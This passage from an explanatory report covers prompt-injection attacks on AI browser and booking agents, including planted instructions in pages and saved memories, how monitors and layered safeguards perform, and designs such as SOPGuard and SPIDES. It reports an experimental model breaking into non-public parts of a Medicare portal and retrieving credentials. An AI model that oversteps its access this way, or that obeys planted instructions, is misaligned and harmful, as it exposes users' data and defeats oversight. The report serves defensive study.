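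Nassi and colleagues also rated the danger of each attack by combining its impact with its likelihood. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where 3 means easiest for the attacker. Take an invitation that an ordinary person could write in a day on a laptop and send at any time (3 points each for equipment, expertise, preparation and timing). It requires the victim's email address (2 points) and takes effect when the victim asks a common question (2 points). Under these rules, its likelihood is

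(3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2) / 6 ≈ 2.7

Anything 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". The overall risk then depends on the impact. Deleting a meeting that the user can easily reschedule has a minor impact, so it is a medium risk. Leaking the user's appointments is a very high risk, and leaking their emails is a critical one.

By this method, 73 per cent of the threats analysed were high risks or worse. The likelihood score behind this figure measures how easy an attack is, not how many people attempt it, so an attack that nobody has tried on a real victim can still score as "very likely".

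The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google responded with more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of planted instructions, which it said were in place before the paper came out. Nassi and colleagues estimated that such measures could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

### Instructions that stay in memory

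Closing a malicious page may not end an attack. If the planted text gets into an assistant's saved memories, it can affect later conversations about unrelated subjects. Nassi and colleagues achieved this with Gemini, and Tenable's attack on ChatGPT also relied on it. An assistant used to book dinner could then favour one restaurant for months.

In October 2025, days after OpenAI launched Atlas, the security company LayerX claimed to have found another way to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memories. In LayerX's account, a user who is signed in to ChatGPT clicks a link to a malicious page. The page makes the browser send ChatGPT a forged request, and the browser automatically attaches the user's cookies. ChatGPT accepts the request as the user's own and saves the attacker's instructions, which it reads the next time the user asks for something.

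This forgery is an old type of attack on websites, and it works without the model reading the malicious page. The same-origin policy offers little protection because it mainly stops a page from reading another site's data and often still lets the page send that site a request. The new consequence with AI is that the forged request can leave behind instructions that the model later follows.

LayerX said the flaw affected ChatGPT in any browser but was worse in Atlas, where users were signed in by default and had weak protection against malicious pages. In its test of 103 such pages, Atlas stopped about 6 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for Chrome and 53 per cent for Edge. LayerX concluded that Atlas users were nearly 90 per cent more vulnerable, which is roughly consistent with Atlas letting through 94 per cent of the pages and the other two about 50 per cent. The test measured how well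 the browsers blocked malicious pages, not how often ChatGPT obeyed them.

OpenAI disputed the main claim. A spokesperson told CSO Online that the company could not reproduce the attack, didn't believe Atlas was vulnerable to it, and had seen no evidence of attackers trying to use it. LayerX withheld the technical details so that attackers couldn't copy them, but this also kept outsiders from checking who was right. Both companies had an interest in the dispute, since LayerX works in security and benefits from attention to such flaws, and OpenAI had just launched Atlas. The claim is therefore much weaker evidence than the attacks on Comet and Gemini, where the companies concerned responded with fixes.

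OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, acknowledged that prompt injection remained unsolved, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Atlas Vulnerability Turns AI Browser Into Weapon*.

### Whether anyone has been harmed

The published reports of these attacks don't identify any user who lost money or data. Brave's attack on Comet was a proof of concept. Nassi and colleagues attacked only their own accounts, and the windows and boiler were in their own homes or under their control. Google called their techniques "theoretical" in its statement, but the experiments worked on the Gemini products people were using.

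Nassi and colleagues themselves list the small number of known attacks outside research among the reasons the industry has tended to rate the risk as low. That small number is a fair reason to doubt that an ordinary restaurant booking is likely to go wrong this way today, but it isn't strong evidence of safety. A victim whose dinner booking went through would have little reason to suspect the agent, and someone who later found a stranger using their account would probably blame a stolen password.

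Attacks could also become more common as more people use agents. Planting instructions in a booking site's reviews gains an attacker very little when hardly anyone sends an agent there. Uber counted four rides requested by agents in a whole week, which suggests that attackers have had few targets. The small number of known attacks so far may therefore be due more to low use than to good security.

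### Exceeding the user's authority without an attacker

An agent can also misuse access on its own. In June 2026, during training and testing, OpenAI gave an experimental model a research question about government spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. The model had trouble getting the figures, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). It then found a way into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files and credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, and apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

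The model was for internal use and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The case therefore doesn't show how a customer's booking agent would behave, but it does show that finding out what an agent did can take a long time. OpenAI identified the breach in August and told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September. In its first email, OpenAI said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), but it later said publicly that the model had accessed them.

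The model in this account treated a barrier as a problem to solve. No stranger's text had misled it, so a filter for malicious instructions would have caught nothing. Booking agents also meet barriers, such as a full restaurant, a members-only page or a site that blocks automated visitors. When Kawale's agent met one, it kept opening new browser sessions until the railway site let it in. He had asked for that persistence, but a user who hasn't said where an agent should stop is relying on the model to decide.

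## Trained resistance and monitoring, and how often they fail

AI companies train web agents to ignore instructions found on web pages, run a second model that looks for such instructions, and sometimes ask the user to watch the agent work. These safeguards all depend on a model or a person recognising an attack. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a browser test in which no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with all its safeguards on. Later that year, researchers attacked agents without those safeguards, and could revise their attacks after each failure. The attacks succeeded on 31 to 95 per cent of tasks, depending on the model.

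### Training, monitors and watching

Anthropic trains Claude to resist these attacks by putting false instructions into simulated web pages and using reinforcement learning to reward the model for recognising and refusing them. If a simulated restaurant page contains a review telling the agent to cancel the user's other bookings, the training rewards the model for ignoring the review. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a library of attacks for this training, drawn from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack works against a current model, the company adds it to the library. The model therefore trains on attacks that somebody has already found, and may or may not resist one that looks different.

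A monitor is a second model that reads the same page as the agent but doesn't carry out the task. Operator had one that could pause it. Claude's monitors, which Anthropic calls probes, scan each page or email before Claude acts on it. If a probe flags something, Claude gets a warning to treat the content with suspicion and to check with the user if necessary. A separate classifier compares each action Claude is about to take with the user's original request. It could, for example, block an agent that was asked to book a table from forwarding an email.

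A developer can update a monitor without retraining the agent. After testers found new attacks in one session, OpenAI updated Operator's monitor in a day, raising the share of attacks it caught from 79 to 99 per cent.

Operator's watch mode, described earlier, relied on the user to notice attacks, and paused the agent on sensitive sites such as email when the user looked away. OpenAI didn't publish a figure for how often a watching user stopped an attack. A user would probably notice the agent opening their inbox in the middle of a restaurant search, but would have little chance of noticing that a planted review had changed which restaurant it chose.

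Claude in Chrome used to ask for approval before each action, but now approves actions itself if its classifier labels them safe. This replaces the user's judgement with another model's, which isn't necessarily less safe, since users may approve requests without reading them. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* explains how to switch back to manual approval, and tells users to stop a task if Claude raises unrelated topics, opens unexpected sites or asks for sensitive information.

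### Operator's figures

In January 2025, OpenAI's safety report on Operator gave the first public baseline for how often a consumer web agent follows injected instructions. The company tested the model on 31 scenarios in which older versions had at some point followed such instructions.

| Version of the model | Susceptibility (%) |
|---|---|
| No mitigations | 62 |
| Written warnings in the model's instructions | 47 |
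| Final model, with further training | 23 |

The scenarios came from past failures, so 23 per cent doesn't mean that nearly a quarter of attacks on the open web would have worked. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and judged only one truly concerning, which the monitor caught. But OpenAI knew about the attacks in these scenarios while it was building the defences, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would work against attacks it hadn't seen.

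OpenAI tested the monitor separately, on 77 injection attempts from its testing sessions. The monitor caught 76 and missed one borderline case, which Operator resisted. The monitor also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, or about 0.34 per cent.

This false-alarm rate seems tiny, but an agent views many screens during a task. If flags are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task of 40 screens is

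1 − (1 − 46/13,704)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

False alarms would stop about 13 per cent of such tasks. In practice, they probably cluster on certain sites, so some users would see many and others almost none.

Most alarms would also be false, because attacks are rare. Suppose one screen in 10,000 contains an injection. The monitor would almost certainly catch it, but would also flag about 34 of the other 9,999 screens. Only about one pause in 35 would be for a real attack, and a user who is used to dismissing false alarms may well dismiss a real one.

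### False alarms in newer monitors

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much larger test of monitors. Most of the team works at Perplexity, which makes Comet. They started with web pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Three AI models voted on which pages contained an injection. The test has 38,675 attacked pages, 32,187 of them with injections from live websites, and each attacked page has a clean copy.

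Planted instructions are therefore more common on live websites than the few publicised attacks suggest. The collection doesn't show what share of all pages contain them, because the researchers began with pages that software had already marked as suspicious.

The clean copies test whether a monitor recognises the injection itself or merely the kind of page that tends to contain one. Chen and colleagues also used the pairs to train a small monitor, BrowseSafe-Guard, by minimising

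L = ½[BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

Here x⁺ is the attacked page, x⁻ is its clean copy, and f is the monitor's score, which should be high for an attack. BCE (binary cross-entropy) penalizes classifying a page wrongly. The last term is a penalty that shrinks as the attacked page's score rises above the clean copy's. In that term, m is the target gap between the two scores and λ is the term's weight. The softplus function brings the penalty smoothly close to zero once the gap is well above m.

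The table shows how well five monitors did when they read each page's code. The shares caught are calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates, and the last column assumes that false alarms are independent.

| Monitor | Attacked pages caught (%) | Clean pages flagged (%) | Chance of a false alarm in 10 clean pages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98 | 1.4 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97 | 14.3 | 79 |
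| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 21.0 | 91 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99 | 25.3 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80 | 4.0 | 34 |

A general-purpose model asked to screen pages would either interrupt most bookings or miss a fifth of the attacks. The false-alarm rates would probably be lower on ordinary restaurant pages, because many of the clean copies come from pages that already seemed suspicious. BrowseSafe-Guard also had an advantage because it was trained on pages from the same collection.

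Some monitors also do much worse on screenshots than on page text. GPT-5.4 nano's best F1 score on text was 78, but it scored 38 on screenshots. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell only from 83 to 79. A monitor's score on page text is therefore weak evidence that it can protect an agent that works from screenshots.

Models also sometimes follow attacks that they can recognise. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models ordinary tasks on the attacked pages, and separately asked the same models whether each page contained an injection. In 74 per cent of cases where a model followed an injection, it flagged the same page in the other test. Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20 per cent of pages, compared with 2 per cent for GPT-5.5. This is a good argument for a separate monitor, since even a second copy of the same model could catch many of the injections that the agent follows.

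### Anthropic's results since August 2025

Anthropic has published the longest series of figures for one browser agent. Each row below gives the attack success rate, the share of attempts that made Claude do what the attacker wanted.

| Date and model | Attacker | Attempts | Without added safeguards (%) | With them (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, Chrome pilot | Anthropic's testers | Not stated; 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6 | 11.2 |
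| November 2025, Opus 4.5 | An automated attacker combining known techniques | 100 per test environment | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| July 2026, Opus 4.8 | Professional testers | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 31.5 | 0.08 |
| July 2026, Mythos 5 | The same | The same | 29.7 | 0 |
| July 2026, Opus 5 | The same | The same | 3.7 | 0 |
| July 2026, Sonnet 5 | The same | The same | 0.93 | 0 |

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* lists its new safeguards as better standing instructions, blocked categories of site and early classifiers. The company tested the agent in an autonomous mode, in which it did not ask the user to approve each action. In a smaller set of tests covering four browser-specific attack types, the new safeguards cut the attack success rate from 35.7 per cent to zero.

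Willison (2025) called 11.2 per cent "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that such a product should be released without completely reliable protection. Attackers have little reason to give up when about one attempt in nine succeeds. Most users were also asked to confirm actions, however, because Anthropic didn't recommend the autonomous mode at the time.

In November, Anthropic reported a rate of 1.4 per cent for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, and warned that even 1 per cent "represents meaningful risk". The safeguards in the July 2026 column are Anthropic's auto mode, which combines the probes with the classifier that checks actions.

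The test became harder, so the table can't be read as a steady improvement. By 2026, no attack in the original test succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without probes and classifiers, so Anthropic retired that test and had professional testers supply stronger attacks. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 failed 16.7 per cent of the time on the new test, about 12 times the rate it published that November for much the same set-up. The stronger attacks are probably the main reason for the difference, though settings and grading also changed.

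The zeros are encouraging, but even with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, an attacker might still be able to break as many as 2.3 per cent of similar scenarios (95 per cent confidence). The results also lack a matching false-alarm rate, so a reader can't tell how often auto mode blocks an action the user wanted.

Anthropic tells users that its configuration for Opus 4.8 cuts attack success to less than 0.08 per cent, and adds that the risk "is not zero". In the July test, 0.08 per cent was one success in 1,290 attempts. In its later post on Claude in Chrome, the company reported a 0.3 per cent attack success rate for another model, Claude Fable 5, with all safeguards on. It checked the successful attacks by hand and rated them low-severity.

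More capable models weren't always harder to attack. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 followed injections about 30 times as often as Sonnet 5. Each new model therefore needs its own test, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Announcements* lists as released on 9 November 2026.

### Claude compared with GPT and Gemini

In July 2026, Anthropic also compared Claude with other companies' models on a test it had built with the security company Gray Swan, British and American government institutes, and other developers. Its 28 scenarios cover coding, software tools and graphical interfaces, so it isn't specifically a browser test. Competition participants wrote the attacks, and the organisers kept 1,130 that tended to work on several models.

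| Model | Success within 15 attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Muse Spark | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9 |

Anthropic switched off its extra safeguards for Claude and reached the other models through their public channels, which may have included safeguards. This set-up didn't favour Claude, but Anthropic chose which results to publish. Anthropic also warned that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result wasn't comparable, because attackers had practised on that model during the competition. The comparison covers only the models, not the rest of each product, so users can't judge from it whether ChatGPT's cloud browser is safer than Claude in Chrome.

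*The Decoder*'s "Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection" contrasted Anthropic's results with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The two positions are compatible, because a defence can stop every attack in a test and still fail against one invented later. Anthropic itself calls the problem a moving target.

### Two independent tests with opposite results

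In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tested whether attacks from earlier research still worked. He rewrote the attacks by hand from the papers' descriptions and tried them on eight mock websites, including an email service and a shop. The benchmark has 793 episodes, but 564 of them were one-step tests on two older models. In those tests, 6.5 per cent of attacks succeeded.

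The main result covers 140 episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on longer tasks. No attack succeeded, which puts the true success rate below about 2.6 per cent for attacks of this kind. Saban excluded a bank task whose correct answer changed during the experiment. With that task included, attacks succeeded in 2 of 158 episodes.

To find out where the resistance came from, he varied the standing instructions given to Sonnet 4.6. Even when the instructions told the model to follow any notice on the page, it resisted every attack in that part of the study, which had 24 episodes. This suggests that training contributed more to the resistance than written warnings did, at least against familiar attacks.

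The absence of successful attacks may overstate the models' resistance. In one set of 20 episodes, GPT-5.4 could complete the harmless task in only 10, so some apparent resistance may have been an inability to do the work at all. Saban also tried an automated attacker, which never succeeded in 100 runs, but it had only five attempts at each target. In a separate test of the same two models as coding agents, the most effective type of attack succeeded in all 40 attempts on Sonnet 4.6 and 79 of 100 on GPT-5.4. Resistance learned on web pages evidently doesn't extend to every kind of text an agent reads.

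*Who Pays the Price?*, the study of shopping agents described earlier, reported much worse results. Wang and colleagues ran 264 attack cases three times on each of four combinations of agent software and model, for 3,168 runs in total. In 1,872 runs, the attack was in the shop's content. In the rest, it changed the user's own request, as a reference for how much an attacker with more access could do.

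| Agent software | Model | Success of attacks in shop content (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | GPT-5 | 41.7 |
| BrowserUse | GPT-5 | 53.0 |
| BrowserUse | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.9 |
| NanoBrowser | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6 |

Attacks that harmed sellers succeeded in 57 to 60 per cent of runs, more often than attacks that harmed the user. Changing the model made a large difference with NanoBrowser and almost none with BrowserUse, so a model that resists attacks in one product may not resist them in another.

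Older models explain part of the gap between the studies, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both date from 2025. The attackers' goals probably mattered too. Attacks worked in 71 to 79 per cent of attempts when the attacker wanted the agent to buy a different product of the kind the user had asked for, compared with about 30 per cent for an unrelated product. A restaurant that wants an agent to choose it over a rival is also substituting one option for a similar one, which the agent can do while appearing to do its job.

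Neither study tested a commercial product with its monitors on. Wang and colleagues didn't evaluate defences, so their figures describe the risk of connecting a model to open-source agent software without adding any. Someone who builds a booking agent at home may be in that position.

They also found that an agent can seem safe because it is incompetent. In one set of cases, attacks succeeded 71 per cent of the time when the agent started at the shop's home page, and 97 per cent when it started on the page with the injection. Many of the agents that started at the home page failed before they reached the attack. As agents get better at finding the right page, they will also reach more pages that contain attacks.

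### Why fixed attacks understate the risk

A fixed set of attacks tests how a model responds to text that someone has already written. Developers can train on those attacks or similar ones, which improves scores even if the model remains vulnerable to others. An attacker can also change the text to try to get around a defence.

To measure the difference, Chen and colleagues took 1,024 tasks from their collection and first tried each injection as they had found it. If an injection failed, an AI system studied the agent's behaviour and rewrote the text, for up to 64 attempts in all. The agents ran in a closed environment with invented private data.

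| Model | Original text (%) | After revision (%) | After revision, goals that changed data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 30.7 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65.2 | 28.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 78.8 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 92.9 | 83.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 95.4 | 91.4 |

Sonnet 5 was the most resistant of the seven models tested when the attacker could revise the text, and Kimi K2 was the least resistant. Results from the original text alone would make Kimi K2 seem safer than Sonnet 5.

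The last column matters most for a calendar because it covers attacks that made the agent change something, such as a file or a message, rather than only distort its answer. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were much better at refusing harmful actions than at keeping false information out of their answers, so an attack on either would be more likely to produce a bad restaurant recommendation than to delete an appointment.

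These tests gave the attacker more help than most real attackers have. Anthropic points out that attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. This objection is fair for a company's private system but weaker for a consumer product, because an attacker can subscribe to the same product and see how it responds.

### From one attempt to a hundred

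If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a defence stops 99 attacks in 100, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

The 63 per cent is the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If 100 people's booking agents each read one planted review, each person has a 1 per cent risk, and on average one of them becomes a victim. One user faces a 63 per cent risk only if their agent meets 100 separate attacks.

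Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be far off. The table compares its predictions with published measurements. These measurements are for models without extra safeguards, except in the Opus 4.5 rows, where The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes the attacks as breaking through the model's safeguards. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures, which come from a test on graphical interfaces.

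| Model | Success at one attempt (%) | Attempts | Measured success (%) | Formula (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 10 | 33.6 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 100 | 63 | 99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 15 | 20.0 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8 | 200 | 78.6 | Nearly 100 |

The formula overestimates here because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and repeating a failed attack in a scenario the model handles well gains little. In Anthropic's browser test, about 48 of 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 without safeguards succeeded, all of them in 11 of the 129 scenarios. The attacker's success rate in those 11 was more than 40%.

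An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, GPT-5.5 followed 0.5 per cent of the original injections. At that rate, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one of 64 independent attempts would succeed, but the revised attacks reached 65 per cent. Against Sonnet 5, they reached only 31 per cent, compared with a predicted 73. A single-attempt score is therefore a poor predictor of a persistent attacker's success.

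Published figures also count success in different ways. In the July browser test, 31.5 per cent of attempts against Opus 4.8 without safeguards succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 81 of the 129 scenarios, or 63 per cent. Figures for two products are comparable only if they count the same thing and allow the same number of attempts.

### The case for layers

Developers reply that no single safeguard has to be perfect. OpenAI designed each of Operator's protections to reduce the risk left by the others, and described confirmations, watch mode and refusals as speed bumps for attackers. An attack planted on a restaurant page would have to mislead the model, evade the monitor, and get past the user who must approve the booking.

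Suppose the model follows 4 per cent of attacks, a page monitor misses 10 per cent, and a classifier that checks actions also misses 10 per cent. If their failures are unrelated, an attack gets through all three with probability

0.04 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0004

or 4 times in 10,000. But suppose the attacks that fool the model are also unusually hard to detect, so that each of the other layers misses half of them. The result is then 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 per cent, which is 25 times as high.

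Anthropic's results contain evidence for both possibilities. The November 2025 probes reduced Opus 4.5's failure rate against the stronger attacks only from 17.6 to 16.7 per cent. In the July test on graphical interfaces, newer probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 from 7.1 to 5.1 per cent, but the attacker broke 8 of the 14 scenarios with the probes on and 7 with them off. In the browser test, which added the classifier that checks actions, the rate for the same model fell from 31.5 to 0.08 per cent. The tests differ, but the results suggest that checking what the agent is about to do stops more attacks than screening what it reads.

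One plausible reason is that an attacker can word an instruction in countless ways, but the harmful action, such as sending the user's emails to a stranger, is harder to disguise as part of booking a table. The check is probably weaker when the harmful action resembles the task, as when an agent books a different restaurant from the one it would otherwise have chosen.

Layers clearly reduce harm, given the large gap between 31.5 and 0.08 per cent. But Willison's objection still applies to accounts where one successful attack would be disastrous, because an attacker looks for the rare case in which every layer fails. OpenAI acknowledged in its report on Operator that many of its layers rely on machine-learning models, and that making such models withstand deliberate attacks was an open research problem.

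## Restrictions enforced outside the model

Software around a model can enforce a rule even when an attacker has deceived the model. If the agent's browser isn't signed in to the user's calendar, malicious instructions in a restaurant review can't make the agent delete an appointment from that calendar. But such rules also block some legitimate tasks or require the user to approve more steps.

### Browsing logged out

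An agent in a browser with no signed-in accounts can do only what any signed-out visitor could do on each site. OpenAI's Atlas had a signed-out mode, and the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work starts signed out. For Claude in Chrome, Anthropic recommends a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts, such as those for banking, healthcare and government services.

Websites enforce this rule themselves, because they don't open an account without a valid session. In a small side experiment by Saban, agents tried to do what the attacker wanted in 5 of 20 runs with malicious text in the page, mostly by opening a page that would send data out. The test sites' login pages limited how far the agents got.

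A logged-out agent can still leak a phone number or make a bad recommendation, as described earlier, and it can't access the user's private calendar. The user can add the event by hand, or ask an assistant with a calendar connector to add it in a new conversation that contains no text from the restaurant's page.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers a stricter ChatGPT setting, Lockdown Mode, for people who handle confidential material. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for business and institutional plans, intended for executives and security teams. OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June.

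Lockdown Mode limits browsing to cached pages, which are copies OpenAI already holds, so browsing sends no live requests outside the company's network. This prevents the leak described earlier, in which an assistant opens a web address that contains the user's data. The setting also disables agent mode, according to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*.

A cached page can't show which tables are free tonight or accept a form, so a user can't book anything while the setting is on. But the user can switch it off for a single chat and leave it on for the others. That would suit someone who mostly discusses client documents with ChatGPT and occasionally wants to book a restaurant.

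The setting doesn't stop planted instructions from reaching the model, and a malicious line in an uploaded file can still produce a wrong answer. It also doesn't change Codex's network access or, in employer-managed workspaces, automatically switch off every connector. OpenAI advises administrators not to allow changes through a connector, even a trusted one, unless they can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. For example, if planted text adds the attacker as a guest to an event, the calendar may email them the event's details.

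### Limiting the agent to named sites

A site limit lets the agent keep its logins but use them only on listed sites. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, a user who approves actions manually can allow Claude to act on a website once, allow all its actions there, or refuse. Even on a site where the user has allowed all actions, Claude asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants another program access. A phone number might count as sensitive, so Claude may ask for approval during a booking on a site the user has already approved.

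Companies can set limits that their employees can't override. An administrator can restrict Claude to a list of approved sites, or block particular sites even if an employee has allowed them. Anthropic advises organisations with sensitive data to choose a short list of approved tools. Claude in Chrome is off by default for organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law. After an owner turns it on, it still can't open any site until the owner allows specific sites or changes the default policy.

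If the list contains only the restaurant's site and the calendar, a planted review can't make the agent open the user's bank or send data to the attacker's own site. It can still make the agent misuse those two sites. Anthropic also tells users to avoid unfamiliar sites and sites with content from unknown people, but that advice is hard to follow when choosing a restaurant by its reviews.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's design, in which Chrome builds two sets of sites for each task. The agent may read pages from the first set, and may read, click and type on pages from the second. Chrome doesn't show the model an embedded panel from any other site, such as an advertisement or the hotel loyalty panel in the earlier example. For the dinner request, the second set would need to include the restaurant's site, and also the calendar's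 site if the agent has to add the event there.

A model decides which sites are relevant, so the list depends partly on its judgement. This model doesn't receive the content of web pages, so text planted there can't influence it directly. A similar model receives a description of each action the agent proposes and can block it. Other parts of the design don't rely on a model's judgement. Chrome checks a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and asks the user before the agent opens one. It also restricts model-written web addresses to known public ones, to stop them carrying private data out.

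Google published this design in December 2025 and at first built only the second set, the sites where the agent may act. Parker gives no figures for how many attacks the design stops or how many tasks it keeps the agent from completing. The design allows data from any site the agent can read to go to any site where it may act. An instruction on the restaurant's page could therefore still make the agent copy the week's appointments into the booking form.

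### Withholding passwords and card details

Some agents keep passwords away from the model so that it can't reveal them. ChatGPT does this with the separate sign-in form described earlier. Claude can use the password manager 1Password, which fills in the login and keeps passwords and one-time codes out of the model's input. Chrome asks the user before it signs in with a saved password, and the model has no direct access to the password store.

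None of this protects an account that is already open, so it wouldn't have stopped Brave's attack on Comet.

Card details can be handled in a similar way. ChatGPT Wallet, for example, gives the merchant a substitute card number. Anthropic is stricter in Chrome and prohibits Claude from making purchases, creating accounts or handling sensitive card data, whatever the user has allowed, so the user has to pay any restaurant deposit. The same list of prohibitions includes "completing instructions from emails or web content". No simple software rule can recognise every such instruction, so at least that prohibition must depend partly on a model's judgement.

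A booking still requires some private data, such as the date and phone number a restaurant needs. The remaining methods control where such data may go.

### Approving data that crosses between sites

The browser's own same-origin policy doesn't cover an agent that reads one site and types into another. In their paper on agentic browsers, Wang and colleagues propose SOPGuard, which extends the policy to the agent. It works in four steps:

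1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the data with the page's origin.
2. When the agent writes something new from that data, such as a summary, the new text inherits the labels of everything that went into it.
3. When the agent is about to type text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin.
4. If any label differs, SOPGuard pauses the agent and asks the user to approve or deny the entry.

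If a text x draws on several pieces of data, its set of labels is the union of theirs:

O(x) = O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ … ∪ Oₙ

Suppose the agent sees that Friday 9 October is free in the user's calendar, takes a phone number from the user's profile on another site, and types the date and number into the restaurant's form. A planted review also contains an instruction to paste the week's appointments into the "special requests" box. The table compares SOPGuard with a strict ban on moving data between sites.

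| What the agent types into the restaurant's site | Label | Strict ban | SOPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party of four, from the user's request | None | Allows it | Allows it |
| 7:30 pm, from the restaurant's list of free tables | Restaurant | Allows it | Allows it |
| Friday 9 October, the free evening | Calendar | Blocks it | Asks the user |
| The phone number | Profile | Blocks it | Asks the user |
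| The week's appointments | Calendar | Blocks it | Asks the user |

The strict ban stops the theft, but it also stops the booking because the restaurant never gets the date or the phone number. SOPGuard allows the booking after the user approves two requests and stops the theft if the user refuses the third.

The user may find it hard to tell these requests apart because SOPGuard's pop-up names only the two sites, and both the free evening and the stolen appointments would go from the calendar to the restaurant. A product would have to show the text being sent for the user to choose well. The check also covers only tools that write text, so an agent that clicks on 9 October in a date picker could probably pass on the date without triggering it.

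Wang and colleagues built a benchmark to measure such leaks. Its closest combination to a booking is a calendar followed by an online form with planted instructions. Comet and Atlas leaked the requested calendar data in all 12 runs of this combination, across four pairings of browser and model. BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent, leaked it in 97 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the model.

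Without an attacker, the leaks depended on the page's layout. BrowserOS copied private data in every run when the private page appeared as a panel inside the public one and the user asked for a summary of the whole page. The researchers saw no leaks when the agent visited the two pages one after the other.

Adding SOPGuard to BrowserOS reduced the leaks to zero in both the attack and the panel tests. It slowed tasks by 2 to 6 per cent and caused no statistically significant loss of completed tasks. On REAL, the test with copies of OpenTable and Google Calendar, BrowserOS running OpenAI's o3 completed 53.4 per cent of tasks without SOPGuard and 52.8 per cent with it. Each comparison used only five runs, so a small loss could have gone undetected.

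SOPGuard still relies on the model for the second step, because the agent identifies which earlier data went into a new piece of text. If the agent attached every label from the whole task, SOPGuard would interrupt harmless entries. The labels chosen by GPT-5.4 and o3 overlapped with the correct ones by at least 95.5 per cent on average, while GPT-5.4-mini did worse. An attacker can target this step by persuading the agent that the stolen appointments came from the restaurant's own page, so that they carry only the restaurant's label and pass the check. When the researchers tried this, automatically refined versions of the attack succeeded slightly more often than ordinary attacks but needed many more attempts.

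### Where the borders between sites mislead

An origin is a crude guide to whether a transfer is safe, so restrictions based on origin can block safe transfers and allow unsafe ones. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each.

In the first task, the user asks an agent to check whether a discount on a speaker is genuine. The agent has to copy the product's name from a deals site to a price-comparison site, which is harmless. SOPGuard still triggered at least one approval request in each of the 25 runs, and 33 in total.

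In the second, a private message on a social network tells the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. The message, the address and the profile are all on the same site, so SOPGuard never prompted the user, and the agent made the address public in all 25 runs.

The calendar has the same weakness. A malicious invitation can contain an instruction for the agent to delete a meeting. Because the invitation and the meeting share an origin, no data crosses between sites and SOPGuard has nothing to check.

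### Tracking trust and secrecy

Information-flow control follows data through a system and blocks its use where a rule forbids it. SPIDES applies this to web agents by giving each element of a page two labels, one for whether the site's operator vouches for the content and one for who may read it, for example only the user and the calendar site. On a restaurant's page, the booking form would count as trusted and the reviews as untrusted.

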